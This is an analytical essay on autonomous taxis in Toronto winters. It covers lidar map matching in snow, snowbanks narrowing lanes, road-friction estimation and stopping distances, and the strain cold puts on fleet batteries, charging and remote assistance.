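Satellite positioning is unreliable in tunnels, between tall buildings and in bad weather (*BEVMAPMATCH*, 2026). Waymo instead matches live sensor data to the map, but describes this method only in outline. *Are We Ready for Radar to Replace Lidar in All-Weather Mapping* (Burnett, Wu and colleagues, 2022) fully describes one such system, built at the University of Toronto. With lidar, it works roughly as follows.

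1. Predict the position. The software takes the last position it confirmed on the map and adds the car's movement since then, which it works out by comparing successive scans.
2. Thin out the scan. Of about 220,000 points, the software keeps at most 20,000 that lie on flat surfaces. Most snowflake points drop out at this stage or during the alignment.
3. Align the scan with the map. The software pairs each point with the nearest point on the map, then shifts and turns the whole scan to shrink the gaps. Some points now have a different nearest neighbour, so it pairs them again and repeats the process until the scan settles.
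4. Estimate the error. The prediction and the alignment each have an uncertainty, which differs by direction. A long, plain wall fixes the car's distance from the wall precisely, but not how far along it the car is.
5. Correct the position. The software combines the prediction with the alignment and gives more weight to whichever is more certain.

The Toronto system carries out the last three steps as one calculation in three dimensions. In one dimension, the corrected position is

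x = (p/σₚ² + m/σₘ²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σₘ²)

Here p is the predicted position, m is the position from the alignment, and each σ is the likely error of the corresponding estimate. Suppose the prediction puts the car 40 cm to the right of the lane's centre, give or take 20 cm, and the alignment puts it 10 cm to the right, give or take 5 cm. The corrected position is about 12 cm to the right, close to the alignment estimate because that estimate is more certain.

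Now suppose the software matches the face of a snowbank to the mapped kerb. The alignment comes out at 70 cm, still with an estimated error of 5 cm because the two surfaces fit closely. The corrected position is then 68 cm, almost all of which is error. The error estimate measures how well the surfaces fit, and is valid only if they are the same surface.

### What snow does to the matching

Snow can cause errors in the car's estimated position on the map, and it can also bury a mapped lane under a snowbank. More accurate positioning would fix only the first problem.

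Falling snow has little effect on a car's estimate of its position. *On the Importance of Quantifying Visibility for Autonomous Vehicles under Extreme Precipitation* (2022) found no clear link between visibility and lidar position error, even when half the laser beams could not get past 8 metres. Buildings are large and do not move, so the lidar needs to hit only some of them to locate the car. Exceptions to the finding included a passing truck that threw powder snow in front of the sensor, and cars that blocked its view.

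Raj Rajamani, an automated-vehicle expert at the University of Minnesota, explained in MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* that lidar and a digital map can place a car within its lane even when the lane lines are hidden. He expected lidar to work less well in falling snow. Falling snow does make lidar worse at detecting objects, but the measurements of positioning are more encouraging.

Snow on the ground causes more trouble than falling snow because it raises the road surface and forms banks parallel to the real kerb but offset from it. In *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (2021), the depth of settled snow severely affected lidar positioning, while the rate of snowfall did not. One robot strayed 2.25 metres from its path before its operators stopped it. Positioning remained reliable near buildings but worsened deep in the woods, which suggests it would work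 better in downtown Toronto than on a ravine road.

In *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation*, Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues (2025) tested old maps in a forest north of Quebec City. In March, with about a metre of snow on the ground, they sent a tracked robot around a 570-metre route using maps recorded the previous November, in January and earlier in March.

With radar and the January map, the robot never lost its position while driving and steered itself for 92% of the route. With the snow-free November map, it lost its position at a sharp turn, and the team gave up there. The map was only part of the problem, because the robot's tracks could not turn on the spot in deep snow.

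Matching lidar scans to the November map failed on ploughed stretches, where snowbanks were up to three metres high. The team fixed this by deleting points less than 1.5 metres above the sensor, which left mostly trees to match. A car in Toronto could use the upper floors of buildings in the same way, provided it kept the low points for detecting people and cars. A street of bungalows set well back from the road would offer less to match.

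The January run also shows the risk of trusting the software's own error estimate. The radar system estimated that the robot was typically 15 cm off its path, but satellite measurements indicated 77 cm. The team suspected that the satellite readings were biased, so the true figure may lie in between.

*One year in a forest* (Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues, 2026), a longer study in the same forest, tested nine methods on 64 km of driving spread over a year. Lidar methods could find their position on a map from another season, while radar and camera methods often failed because too few features matched. The snow there was far deeper than Toronto's usually is, and *FoMo* (Boxan, 2026) reports roadside banks that often exceeded three metres. Cities also plough, which limits how much the street changes, so the forest results are closer to a worst case than to an ordinary January in Toronto.

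### The Boreas tests in Toronto

The most relevant evidence comes from Boreas, a University of Toronto research car. Burnett, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Boreas*, report driving it repeatedly around the same 8 km suburban route for a year from November 2020. Including a few drives elsewhere, the team recorded 44 drives covering more than 350 km, in sun, rain, darkness and snow. The car had a 128-beam lidar, a rotating radar and a camera. After each drive, the team combined satellite, motion and wheel data to calculate the car's true position, with a typical error of less than 5 cm.

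For the lidar and radar comparison, the team made maps from a snow-free drive on 26 November 2020 and tested them on six later drives, including one in a snowstorm on 26 January 2021. The table gives the root-mean-square error, an average that weights large errors more heavily.

| Sensor and map | Sideways error, snowstorm | Lengthways error, snowstorm | Sideways error, all six drives | Lengthways error, all six drives |
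|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar on a lidar map | 2.3 cm | 2.6 cm | 3.2 cm | 3.9 cm |
| Radar on a radar map | 4.8 cm | 5.5 cm | 6.0 cm | 7.4 cm |
| Radar on a lidar map | 9.5 cm | 12.8 cm | 7.0 cm | 12.4 cm |

The team had expected radar to be more accurate than lidar in the storm, but lidar was about twice as accurate even though ice blocked a quarter of its view. All of these errors are small enough for city driving. A car two metres wide in a three-metre lane has half a metre to spare on each side. The lidar errors are about as small as the team could measure, so the snowstorm result does not mean that snow improved the positioning.

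The software could still locate the car with an iced-over lidar because it could match buildings in the unblocked three-quarters of the sensor's view. The lidar could not have detected a pedestrian in the blocked quarter, so accurate positioning in a storm is not evidence that the car can drive safely in one.

The same laboratory has since tested more roads. *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 drives totalling 643 km on nine routes between December 2024 and September 2025. About half of the suburban drives took place after a major snowstorm had left snowbanks along the road, which let the team use lidar to compare maps of the same streets with and without snow.

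| Street when mapped | Street when tested | Sideways error | Lengthways error | Height error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 1.4 cm | 3.3 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Clear | Snowbanks | 2.5 cm | 4.0 cm | 18.9 cm |
| Snowbanks | Clear | 2.2 cm | 4.4 cm | 17.1 cm |
| Snowbanks | Snowbanks | 2.1 cm | 4.3 cm | 5.6 cm |

Sideways error stayed below 3 cm in every combination, but height error was several times larger when the street had snow and the map did not, or the reverse. The software was lining up the top of the snow with bare ground. *2Fast-2Lamaa* (2024) found the same pattern in the earlier Boreas recordings with different software, so it is probably not specific to one program.

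A height error of 19 cm is slightly more than the height of a typical kerb. The car's estimated tilt was also off by about 0.15 degrees, enough to place an object 50 metres to the side 13 cm too high or too low. Errors this large could matter if the software uses the mapped ground to separate the road from low objects on it. The map made in snow was no better on bare streets, so Waymo could not solve the problem by mapping only in January.

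The results are weakest for the places where a Toronto taxi would be busiest. The new recordings include an urban route with trams and crowds, but tall buildings disrupted the satellite signals there. Measurements of the same spot differed by up to 80 cm between drives, so the team left the route out of the positioning results.

Lidar matching also failed on all 12 test drives along the tunnel route and another highway route, where long, repetitive walls gave the software little to match. Overall, it failed on 14 of 42 drives. Waymo's failure rate should be much lower, because the team deliberately kept settings tuned for suburban and industrial roads and Waymo can use more sensors. But Toronto's expressways also have long concrete barriers, so good results on side streets would not show how well a car keeps track of its position on the expressways.

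### When the mapped lane is no longer usable

Suppose a residential street has a mapped lane 3.5 metres wide, and a snowbank covers 1.2 metres of it along the kerb. The usable part is now 2.3 metres wide, and its centre is 60 cm from the mapped centre line. That shift is more than 20 times the sideways error of the Boreas lidar. Even if a car's position were measured to the centimetre, it would scrape the bank if it followed the mapped centre line. If parked cars also stick out on the other side, the lane may be too narrow to use.

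Yang and Bos (2026), in *Tracking the Invisible*, point out that traffic on a snowy road also wears new paths, shifting the centres of the lanes and changing their widths. The mapped lane may then straddle two sets of tire tracks, with a ridge of packed snow between them.

Yang and Bos trained software to find the tracks by combining an ordinary camera with a thermal one, because packed snow gives off more infrared than loose snow. They used the car's own recorded path to label most of the tracks automatically. They report better results than comparison methods, but they had only 951 original images, and their recordings came mostly from rural and semi-rural roads. Waymo's published sensor list does not include a thermal camera, so its cars would have to find the tracks with ordinary cameras and lidar.

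Roadside objects can show where the original lane was. *SnowyLane* (2025) describes software that finds snow-covered lanes on rural roads from the marker posts beside them. Lamp posts could do the same in Toronto, but they would not show where traffic is driving today. The car needs the original lane for some rules, such as which lane may turn left, and the current one for steering. Choosing a path when the two differ is a separate problem.

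Waymo's cars have had trouble with unusable lanes in places without snow. On 18 May 2026, seven of them drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a recall filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The filing attributed this not to the map but to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo pauses US freeway robo-taxis to update software* reported that Waymo also paused its freeway service while it improved how the cars handle construction and flooded roads. Cones marked the closed lanes in the Bay Area, but a lane that gradually disappears under ploughed snow may have no cone or sign to show where it ends.

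### How Waymo updates its maps

Waymo has long said that its cars can drive when the map is out of date. In its 2020 post, Waymo said a car compares live sensor data with its onboard map and, if it detects a change in the road, can take another route and alert the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time. For lasting changes, such as a new crosswalk, the cars upload data and Waymo updates the map. The company had automated most of this process, but its mapping team checked some changes first.

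Newer posts describe a system that depends less on the stored map. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the company's main AI model can produce high-definition maps from sensor data and predict what other road users will do. In August, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) called the map a "prior", a starting assumption that the car weighs against live data. It said the map is especially helpful in poor visibility and frees computing power for anything new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

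This design is sensible for winter because the car can disregard a mapped lane when its sensors detect a snowbank there. It works less well when unbroken snow covers the road, because the car may then rely mainly on the map to locate the lanes, and its sensors may not detect enough to reveal an error in the map.

Waymo says that in winter each car acts as a "mobile weather station" and shares its data with the other cars in the city. A taxi that finds an icy hill could warn the next taxi. But Waymo does not say how long a warning takes to arrive, how narrow a lane must become before the cars report it, or how the system determines that a report is out of date.

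How long the fleet keeps a report matters more for snow than for most road changes. A new crosswalk stays where it is, but a snowbank may grow for a week and then disappear overnight when a city crew hauls it away. If the fleet drops reports too soon, each taxi will encounter the same blocked street separately, and if it keeps them too long, taxis will avoid streets that have reopened.

Blockage reports also depend on how often the cars pass. If a Waymo car uses a side street only twice a day, 12 hours apart, a blockage could go unreported for up to 12 hours. The taxi that finds it would get no warning and may have a passenger waiting at the far end.

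### What the mapping phase should produce

Waymo has not published criteria for finishing the mapping, so the tests proposed here are inferences from the research above. Waymo could start all of them while people are still driving its cars, because the software can calculate a car's position without steering.

Waymo should drive the same streets bare and snow-covered. It can make the bare map from this autumn's runs, but would then need runs during a storm, a day or two later, once ploughs have built up the banks, and after a partial thaw. The sample should include streets between tall buildings, suburban streets with few tall objects, and expressways with long barriers. Waymo should test each map against both bare and snowy streets, as Lisus and colleagues did, because a good match between two January drives would hide the height error they found.

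The results should give position error by snow depth and record the height of roadside banks separately, because a ploughed street can have bare asphalt beside a metre-high bank. They should report rare errors as well as averages, because rare errors matter most. If the software calculates the car's position ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean three or four bad positions every hour. Waymo should also report how often the true error exceeds the software's estimate of it, because the car would then rely on a wrong position.

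Satellite positions downtown can be off by more than the errors Waymo needs to detect, so Waymo would have to check the car's estimated position against something more reliable, such as surveyed markers on buildings. If this winter's Jaguars carry the older sensors, Waymo would also have to repeat a sample of the runs with the sixth-generation system.

To test map updates, Waymo should measure how long the first car to reach a closed or narrowed lane takes to recognize the change, how long the warning takes to reach the other cars, and how long the warning stays on the map after the street reopens. Staff could note when a plough leaves a ridge or a crew clears it, then compare those times with the cars' records. They should also count false closures, because a system that marks every snowy street as blocked would score well on speed. With only a few cars in the city, Waymo can't yet measure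 how quickly a full fleet would find a blockage, but it can test everything that happens after a car reaches one.

Finally, Waymo should publish its coverage by type of street, both bare and in snow. A single citywide figure could be high even if most of the difficult streets were missing. Waymo needs to drive the streetcar routes when snow is piled at the stops, where it may hide the usual kerb and passengers may be standing in the road. Side streets need the most repeat runs in winter, because they stay snowy longest and probably have the fewest Waymo cars passing to report changes.

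## Choosing speed and path on slippery, narrowed streets

Even with clean sensors and an accurate position on the map, a car still has to choose its speed and path. On dry pavement, the tires can nearly always deliver the braking and steering that the planning software commands. On snow or ice they may not, and the software has to choose a speed before it has an exact measure of the grip. It must also allow for drivers and pedestrians who behave differently in winter.

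### Grip and stopping distance

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay before the brakes take hold, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The friction coefficient, μ, is the maximum deceleration the tires can produce on level ground, as a fraction of g.

Stopping distance is the distance covered before braking starts plus the braking distance. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, a half-second delay in braking adds 5.6 m on any surface. The braking distance grows quickly as grip falls.

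| Surface | Value of μ | Braking distance from 40 km/h | Speed that gives a 9 m braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 9 m | 40 km/h |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 13 m | 34 km/h |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 31 m | 21 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 63 m | 15 km/h |

Packed snow offers less than a third of the grip of dry asphalt, but braking distance increases with the square of speed. A car that needs 9 m to brake from 40 km/h on dry asphalt can therefore stop in the same distance on packed snow by slowing to 21 km/h beforehand.

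The values for snow and ice come from HPWizard's *Tire friction and rolling resistance coefficients*, a page on a car-performance website. That page lists 0.80 to 0.90 for dry asphalt, so the table's 0.7 is slightly conservative. Autosphere's *Snow Testing* (2022) gives 0.25 as typical for tire tests on snow.

*Detecting general road weather conditions* (Silver, Gutmann and James, 2020), a patent Waymo filed in 2018, uses similar numbers. It suggests that a car might assume it can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, 5 on a wet one, 2 to 3 on snow and 0.5 on ice. Dividing by g gives μ of about 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 to 0.3, and 0.05. The figure for ice is half the one in the table, and a car braking at 0.5 m/s² would need 123 m to stop from 40 km/h.

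A 5% downhill slope effectively reduces μ by 0.05, which doubles the braking distance on ice to 126 m. On a 10% downhill slope with μ at 0.1, the car could not stop.

Turning also uses up grip. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) explains that the friction coefficient μ limits braking and cornering forces combined. On a corner with a 10 m radius, a car can reach about 30 km/h on dry asphalt but only 11 km/h on ice. At those speeds it has no grip left for braking, so it must slow down before it turns.

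### Tires and traction control

The rubber in all-season tires stiffens below about 7 °C and loses grip even on dry roads, according to Road Safety at Work's *Vehicles Take Longer to Stop in Poor Conditions* (2025). AutoTrader (2023) reported that winter tires can halve the emergency braking distance from 40 km/h, in an article about a tire maker's test event. But to legally count as a winter tire in Canada, a tire needs only 10% more traction on packed snow than a reference tire, according to Transport Canada's *Winter tires* (2019).

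Quebec is the only province that requires winter tires everywhere, so some of the cars around a Toronto robotaxi will probably have all-season tires. Waymo doesn't say in its post about winter driving which tires its own cars will use.

Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the brakes many times a second to keep the wheels from locking. HPWizard lists a peak μ of 0.10 on ice, falling to 0.07 once the tire slides. Locked wheels would therefore lengthen the 63 m stop to 90 m and leave the car unable to steer. Traction control cuts power to wheels that spin when the car accelerates. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to straighten a car starting to skid. Rajamani, the Minnesota engineer, told MPR News that he would expect Waymo's cars to have something similar, and that they might drive slowly and manoeuvre more carefully on slippery roads.

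These systems help a car use the available grip but can't increase it. The National Academies note that on snow and ice, the strength of the snow or ice limits friction because that layer gives way under the tire.

### How a car estimates grip

A car can't measure the friction coefficient μ just by driving along. If it brakes at 1 m/s² and the tires hold, μ must be at least 0.1, but it could be as high as 0.8. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) explains that the limit becomes clear only when a tire gets close to it. Until then, the software has to rely on indirect evidence.

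One way to estimate grip is from the appearance of the road ahead. Cameras can pick up the colour and texture of snow, and lidar can detect changes in how strongly the surface reflects light. In *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features*, Ojala and Alamikkotervo (2024) trained software on images from Finnish roadside cameras, using grip readings from nearby optical sensors as the correct values. They collected 48,791 images from 58 cameras and tested the software at stations not used in training. Its average error was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

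That scale covers sensor readings from 0.09 to 0.82, so the average error is about 0.11 in the original readings. If those readings roughly equal μ, an error of that size is much more dangerous on a slippery road. On a dry road where μ is 0.7, an estimate of 0.81 makes the predicted braking distance from 40 km/h only about a metre too short. On packed snow where μ is 0.2, an estimate of 0.31 gives a braking distance of 20 m when the car needs 31 m.

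Other camera systems sort roads into categories. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) used about 22,000 images from New York State's road cameras, along with weather data, to classify roads as severe snow, snow, wet, dry, poor visibility or obstructed. Its software was correct 81.5% of the time on cameras not used in training. It had no category for ice, even though mistakes matter most on that surface.

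A car's own camera has a lower, narrower view than a roadside one. *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023) describes software that estimates grip from windshield camera images and gives a range as well as a single value. The range makes the estimate more useful for planning, because the car can choose a speed that is safe for the lowest grip in that range.

Wheel slip provides a second kind of evidence. It is the difference between the speed of the tire's surface and the speed of the car, divided by the speed of the car. If the car is moving at 40 km/h and the tire's surface at 38 km/h, the slip is 5%. A slippery road produces more slip for the same braking force, but at a steady speed the slip is so small that it is hard to measure with ordinary wheel sensors.

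*Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) describes models that detect snow and ice from subtle patterns in wheel speed, wheel torque and acceleration. The researchers recorded about 10 hours of driving on snow and ice and 20 hours on dry or damp roads, in an electric car with winter tires. One model detected 92% of the snow and ice samples, and another detected 89%. Both gave few false warnings on dry roads.

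Those results probably overstate how well the method would work in Toronto. The team left out wet roads and slush, and did not separate snow from ice, although ice can double the braking distance. Some test samples may also have overlapped with training samples from the same drive. The expected delay is about three seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 33 m. The car could therefore adjust its speed for the rest of the street, but could not react in time to a patch of ice just ahead.

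A car can use weather data to estimate how slippery a street is before reaching it. *Roadway Friction Modeling*, an Iowa report, found that roadside measurements of temperature, humidity, water and snow depth could produce an accurate model of friction. It also found that different friction sensors gave similar readings on roads with good grip but could disagree when grip was low. This makes friction estimates difficult to check on slippery roads, where they matter most.

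Cars can also share what they measure. Ojala's method uses the record of a completed drive to find the moments when a tire slipped enough to reach its limit, and calculates μ from the forces at those moments. It then fits a curve through the results to estimate grip along the whole route, with a margin of error. It beat common real-time methods, but only in simulation. A fleet of carefully driven taxis might produce little of this data, because good driving rarely pushes tires to their limit.

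The Waymo patent proposes that, on a straight road with nobody close behind, the car could deliberately brake for between 0.1 and 2 seconds to check whether its wheels begin to lose grip. For tests on a patch of road that might be slippery, Silver and colleagues suggest limits such as having no passengers on board and no other vehicles within 250 to 400 m. A taxi on a busy Toronto street would rarely meet those conditions, so it would get more information from routine braking at lights and stop signs, which the patent also proposes using.

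Whenever the car brakes, it can compare its actual movement with its expected movement. The patent's example thresholds include a difference of 50 cm along the road, 30 cm to the side or 1 m/s in speed. If the software commands a deceleration of 3 m/s² and the icy road allows only 1 m/s², the speed is off by 1 m/s after half a second. A car that began at 40 km/h has travelled about 5 m by then. The car can detect the poor grip quickly once it brakes hard enough, but it may be going too fast by then to stop in time.

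A patent describes what a company wants to protect, so Waymo's cars may work differently. Waymo was still pursuing the idea in June 2024, when it filed a European application also titled *Detecting general road weather conditions*.

### Black ice and streetcar rails

Black ice is a thin, clear film of ice. If software mistakes it for a wet road, the software may calculate a braking distance of 13 m from 40 km/h when the car needs 63 m. Temperature alone can't distinguish the two, because salt can keep a road wet below freezing while an unsalted patch beside it turns to ice. Dedicated optical sensors can use infrared light to tell water from ice, but Waymo hasn't said whether its lidars can do this.

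In *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, a November 2025 news article, Waymo representative Chen said the company's system at the time was already trained on icy roads and could handle black ice. The claim came without a detection rate or a braking distance. A car could "handle" black ice by driving slowly whenever ice is possible, which would be safe but would slow trips on many winter nights.

Slippery spots on polished streetcar rails are hard to detect because the rails are so narrow. A camera system that gives one grip value for the whole road would average out their low grip. A tire that crosses a rail at a right angle loses grip too briefly for the car to measure, and usually too briefly to matter. The danger is greater when a car brakes or turns with its wheels running along the rails, which is more likely if a snowbank has pushed traffic towards the middle of the street.

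The wheels on one side may then be on wet steel while the others are on asphalt. Braking is stronger on the asphalt side, which pulls the car towards it. Stability control can counter the pull, but only by braking less. Hariharan and colleagues plan to test surfaces that differ between the two sides of the car, and the other studies above give no results for streetcar rails. Waymo can mark the rails on its map, so the simplest precaution is to finish braking before the wheels reach them.

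### What Waymo says its software can do

In October 2025, Waymo said its AI could distinguish between snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. When the system detects less traction, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking. Waymo said the car responds to what it "sees (and feels)", which suggests it combines the appearance of the road with the behaviour of the wheels. The system also makes inferences from what other road users do.

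This design is sensible because a camera can give early warning of a surface, and wheel measurements can then be used to confirm or correct that warning. Hariharan and colleagues recommend the same approach, running several methods side by side so that disagreement between them lowers confidence in the result.

Waymo has not published evidence of how well its software identifies road surfaces. The most useful figure would be how often the software labels ice as normal road, broken down by day and night and by whether the road nearby is wet. Waymo also hasn't said how far ahead the car can identify a surface, what braking rate it assumes on each one, or what it does when data from the camera and the wheels conflict. Waymo says it has practised losing traction on ice at closed courses, but it has given no stopping distances from those tests.

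### Where to put the wheels

Speed and path affect each other, because grip varies across the width of a snowy street. Yang and Bos cite off-road research in which following existing ruts improved traction and reduced sideways sliding in turns. Drivers on snowy roads tend to follow the same tracks, so a car that follows them is easier for other drivers to predict.

But ruts are not always the best place to drive, because repeated traffic can polish packed snow into ice while the rougher snow beside it still gives some grip. The Waymo patent describes having several cars try slightly different positions in a snowy lane and comparing their grip. That could work on a wide road, but on a side street with a single pair of ruts, a car may only be able to choose its speed.

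### How other road users change in winter

Other road users are likely to move differently in winter, so the software has to adjust its predictions. People walk along the road when the sidewalk is buried in snow, sometimes with their backs to traffic, whereas most pedestrians on the road in a warm city are crossing it. Drivers going in opposite directions take turns using a single pair of ruts. A plough may stop, back up or swing wide at a corner to push snow out of the way.

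Drivers also slide through stops they meant to make. A car travelling at 30 km/h, 20 m from a stop sign, needs only 5 m to brake to a stop on dry asphalt, so a model trained on dry roads would reasonably predict that it will stop. On ice the car needs 35 m, and even with the hardest possible braking it will cross the line at about 20 km/h. To handle this, the software described in the patent adjusts its predictions to the road conditions and estimates how much nearby vehicles are slipping.

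Prediction models get worse on unfamiliar scenes. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on about 45,000 scenes that Waymo released for research. When the test scenes differed from the training data, such as by having unusual road layouts or more dangerous traffic, the average error in each road user's final predicted position rose by between 11% and 21%, compared with less than 1% when scenes were split at random between training and testing. In the more dangerous scenes, predicted paths came too close to another road user about 26% more often.

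Those tests provide no direct evidence about driving in snow. Navarro and colleagues note that driving datasets of this kind generally don't record the weather. *Shifts* (2021), a collection of recordings from self-driving cars, is an exception. It leaves snow out of the training data and uses it to test how well models perform when conditions change.

Ideally, a model would at least detect that a scene is unfamiliar, so that the car could slow down. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) tested this kind of detection on the *Shifts* recordings. Its method scored 71% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%, up from 56.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The unfamiliar scenes included new cities, rain and sleet as well as snow, so the score for snow alone could be higher or lower.

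Waymo's own models are probably better prepared than these. By October 2025 the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, and it can replay those scenes in simulation or give them extra weight in training. But that distance is equal to less than 0.1% of the more than 100 million miles it had driven with no one at the wheel, mostly in places with little snow. Rare winter events, such as a car sliding backwards down a hill, might appear only a few times in the snowy driving.

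Careful driving can lead to a rear-end collision when the car behind is too close. In August, a driver in Denver hit the back of a Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). The risk grows on snow if the two cars have different tires.

Suppose a robotaxi on winter tires has a friction coefficient of 0.3 with the road, and the car behind, on all-seasons, has only 0.15. Both are travelling at 40 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the robotaxi brakes as hard as it can, it stops in 21 m, while the other car needs 59 m. The driver would have to be following at least 38 m back to avoid a crash. If the robotaxi starts braking earlier and brakes only as hard as the other car can, a gap of 17 m is enough. A winter driving system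 should therefore plan its stops for the following car's grip as well as its own, unless it has to brake hard to avoid hitting someone.

### One side street from start to finish

Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger along a Toronto side street two evenings after a storm. It is −4 °C after a mild afternoon. Parked cars line the right side and a snowbank the left, with one rutted lane between them leading to an all-way stop. The road looks like packed snow, so the software assumes a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.2 and drives at 25 km/h. With a half-second delay before braking, the taxi can stop in about 16 m.

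A car turns into the street 60 m ahead and comes towards the taxi, also at 25 km/h. Its driver, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, would need about 23 m to stop on packed snow, and both cars could stop with 21 m to spare. On ice, the taxi would need 28 m and the other car 35 m, a total of 63 m, which is 3 m more than the space between them. The software can't yet rule out ice, so it should start slowing down at once instead of waiting to see what the other driver does.

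There is an opening between two parked cars 20 m ahead. The taxi brakes at 1.5 m/s² and slows to 10 km/h in about 17 m. Because it slowed as planned, μ must be at least 0.15 on that stretch, although it could be lower further along. If the snow in the opening isn't deep enough to trap the taxi, it pulls in and waits. The software still has to allow for the other driver braking late and sliding towards the taxi. Without the opening, one of the cars would have had to reverse.

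Once the other car has passed, the taxi continues to the stop sign. Traffic has polished the last 12 m of snow before the line, and afternoon meltwater has frozen on top. The patch looks like wet asphalt on camera, but another Waymo car reported wheel slip there an hour earlier, so the software uses the patent's figure for ice, 0.5 m/s². It slows the taxi to 10 km/h on the packed snow, where the tires still grip, and then brakes gently on the ice. From that speed the taxi needs about 8 m to stop, which leaves 4 m before the line.

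A snowbank hides the cross street, so the taxi creeps forward at walking pace until its sensors can see past it. Another car is coming from the left at 30 km/h and is 20 m from its own stop sign. That car may well slide through, so the taxi waits until it has stopped or cleared the intersection. The taxi then turns right at less than 11 km/h.

Without the earlier report of ice, the taxi might have approached the stop line as if the road were wet. A comfortable stop from 25 km/h, at 2 m/s², starts about 12 m before the line. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the tires could provide only half that deceleration, and the taxi would enter the intersection at about 18 km/h. Detecting the slip as soon as braking began would not prevent this, because even the hardest possible stop would take 25 m.

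## Cold batteries, stranded cars and the decision to stop service

A driverless taxi company has to keep enough cars charged on a cold day and take them off the road before a storm makes driving unsafe. These tasks are connected because a car stuck in the snow uses its battery to keep the passenger warm.

### What cold does to an electric fleet

Cold slows the chemistry in a lithium-ion battery, so it delivers less energy. Heating the cabin reduces the energy left for driving even more. A gasoline car warms its cabin with waste heat from the engine, but an electric car has to draw most of that heat from the battery.

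The American Automobile Association measured both effects in 2019. At −7 °C, five electric cars lost an average of 12% of their range with the heating off and 41% with it on. In February 2025, the Canadian Automobile Association drove newer models between Ottawa and Mont-Tremblant at −7 to −15 °C, and the cars lost 14% to 39% of their range. Neither test included the Jaguar I-Pace, which had an original US range rating of 377 km. Losses like those in the Canadian test would leave it with 230 to 324 km, before counting the power that Waymo's sensors and computers use.

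City taxis probably lose more range in the cold than cars on a highway trip, because a heater's energy use depends on time rather than distance. A 3-kilowatt heater adds 0.03 kWh per kilometre at 100 km/h but 0.15 kWh at 20 km/h, a plausible average speed for downtown traffic. A taxi also loses warm air whenever a passenger opens the door.

Cold batteries also take longer to charge. Charging one too quickly can cause metallic lithium to build up inside and permanently reduce its capacity, so the car limits the current until the battery warms up. A taxi's battery is fairly warm after hours of driving but gets cold if the car sits outside through a storm, so charging may be slowest when the company is trying to restart service.

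The next table gives an invented example. Each car uses 60 kWh between charges, about two-thirds of an I-Pace's 90 kWh battery, and carries riders or waits for them whenever it is not charging.

| | Mild day | Cold day |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4 kW | 5 kW |
| Sensors, computers and sensor heaters | 1.5 kW | 2 kW |
| Cabin heating and ventilation | 0.5 kW | 3 kW |
| Total | 6 kW | 10 kW |
| Service per charge | 10 hours | 6 hours |
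| Time on the charger | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| Service per day | 21.8 hours | 19.2 hours |

The car runs for 40% less time on each charge but loses only 2.6 hours of service a day, or 12%, because charging takes up a fairly small part of the day. If staff also spend 20 minutes clearing snow off the car at each visit, it loses another 0.8 hours.

This assumes that a charger is always available. A fleet of 100 cars would keep about nine chargers busy on the mild day and 20 on the cold one. With only 12 chargers, each car would average 11.5 hours of service on the cold day, a little over half the mild-day figure. Charging overnight, when few people want rides, would reduce the loss. Even so, the number of chargers could matter more to a Toronto service than the range of each car.

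Winter also adds work at the depot. Staff have to plough the parking bays, where the piles of snow take up space, and free frozen charging connectors. They also have to brush off roofs, because loose snow can slide over a sensor when the car brakes. Passengers bring in slush and salt on their boots, so the cabins need cleaning more often. Waymo said in its October 2025 winter post that it was working on keeping its fleet "clean and charged in freezing temperatures", but it gave no figures for range, charging time or staffing.

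### How a driverless car ends a trip it cannot finish

A car that cannot continue normally can contact remote staff, who look at its camera images and answer questions such as whether a lane is open. It can also pull over out of traffic. If neither works, it can stop where it is. Ontario allows driverless testing only if the car can reach a safe stop, but a snowy street may have few safe places to stop.

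Remote assistance works best when only a few cars need help at a time. In December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, affecting nearly one-third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars asked a person for a "confirmation check" before crossing the dark intersections. Hundreds of requests overwhelmed the system and 1,600 cars stalled, according to the San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Waymo attributed the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

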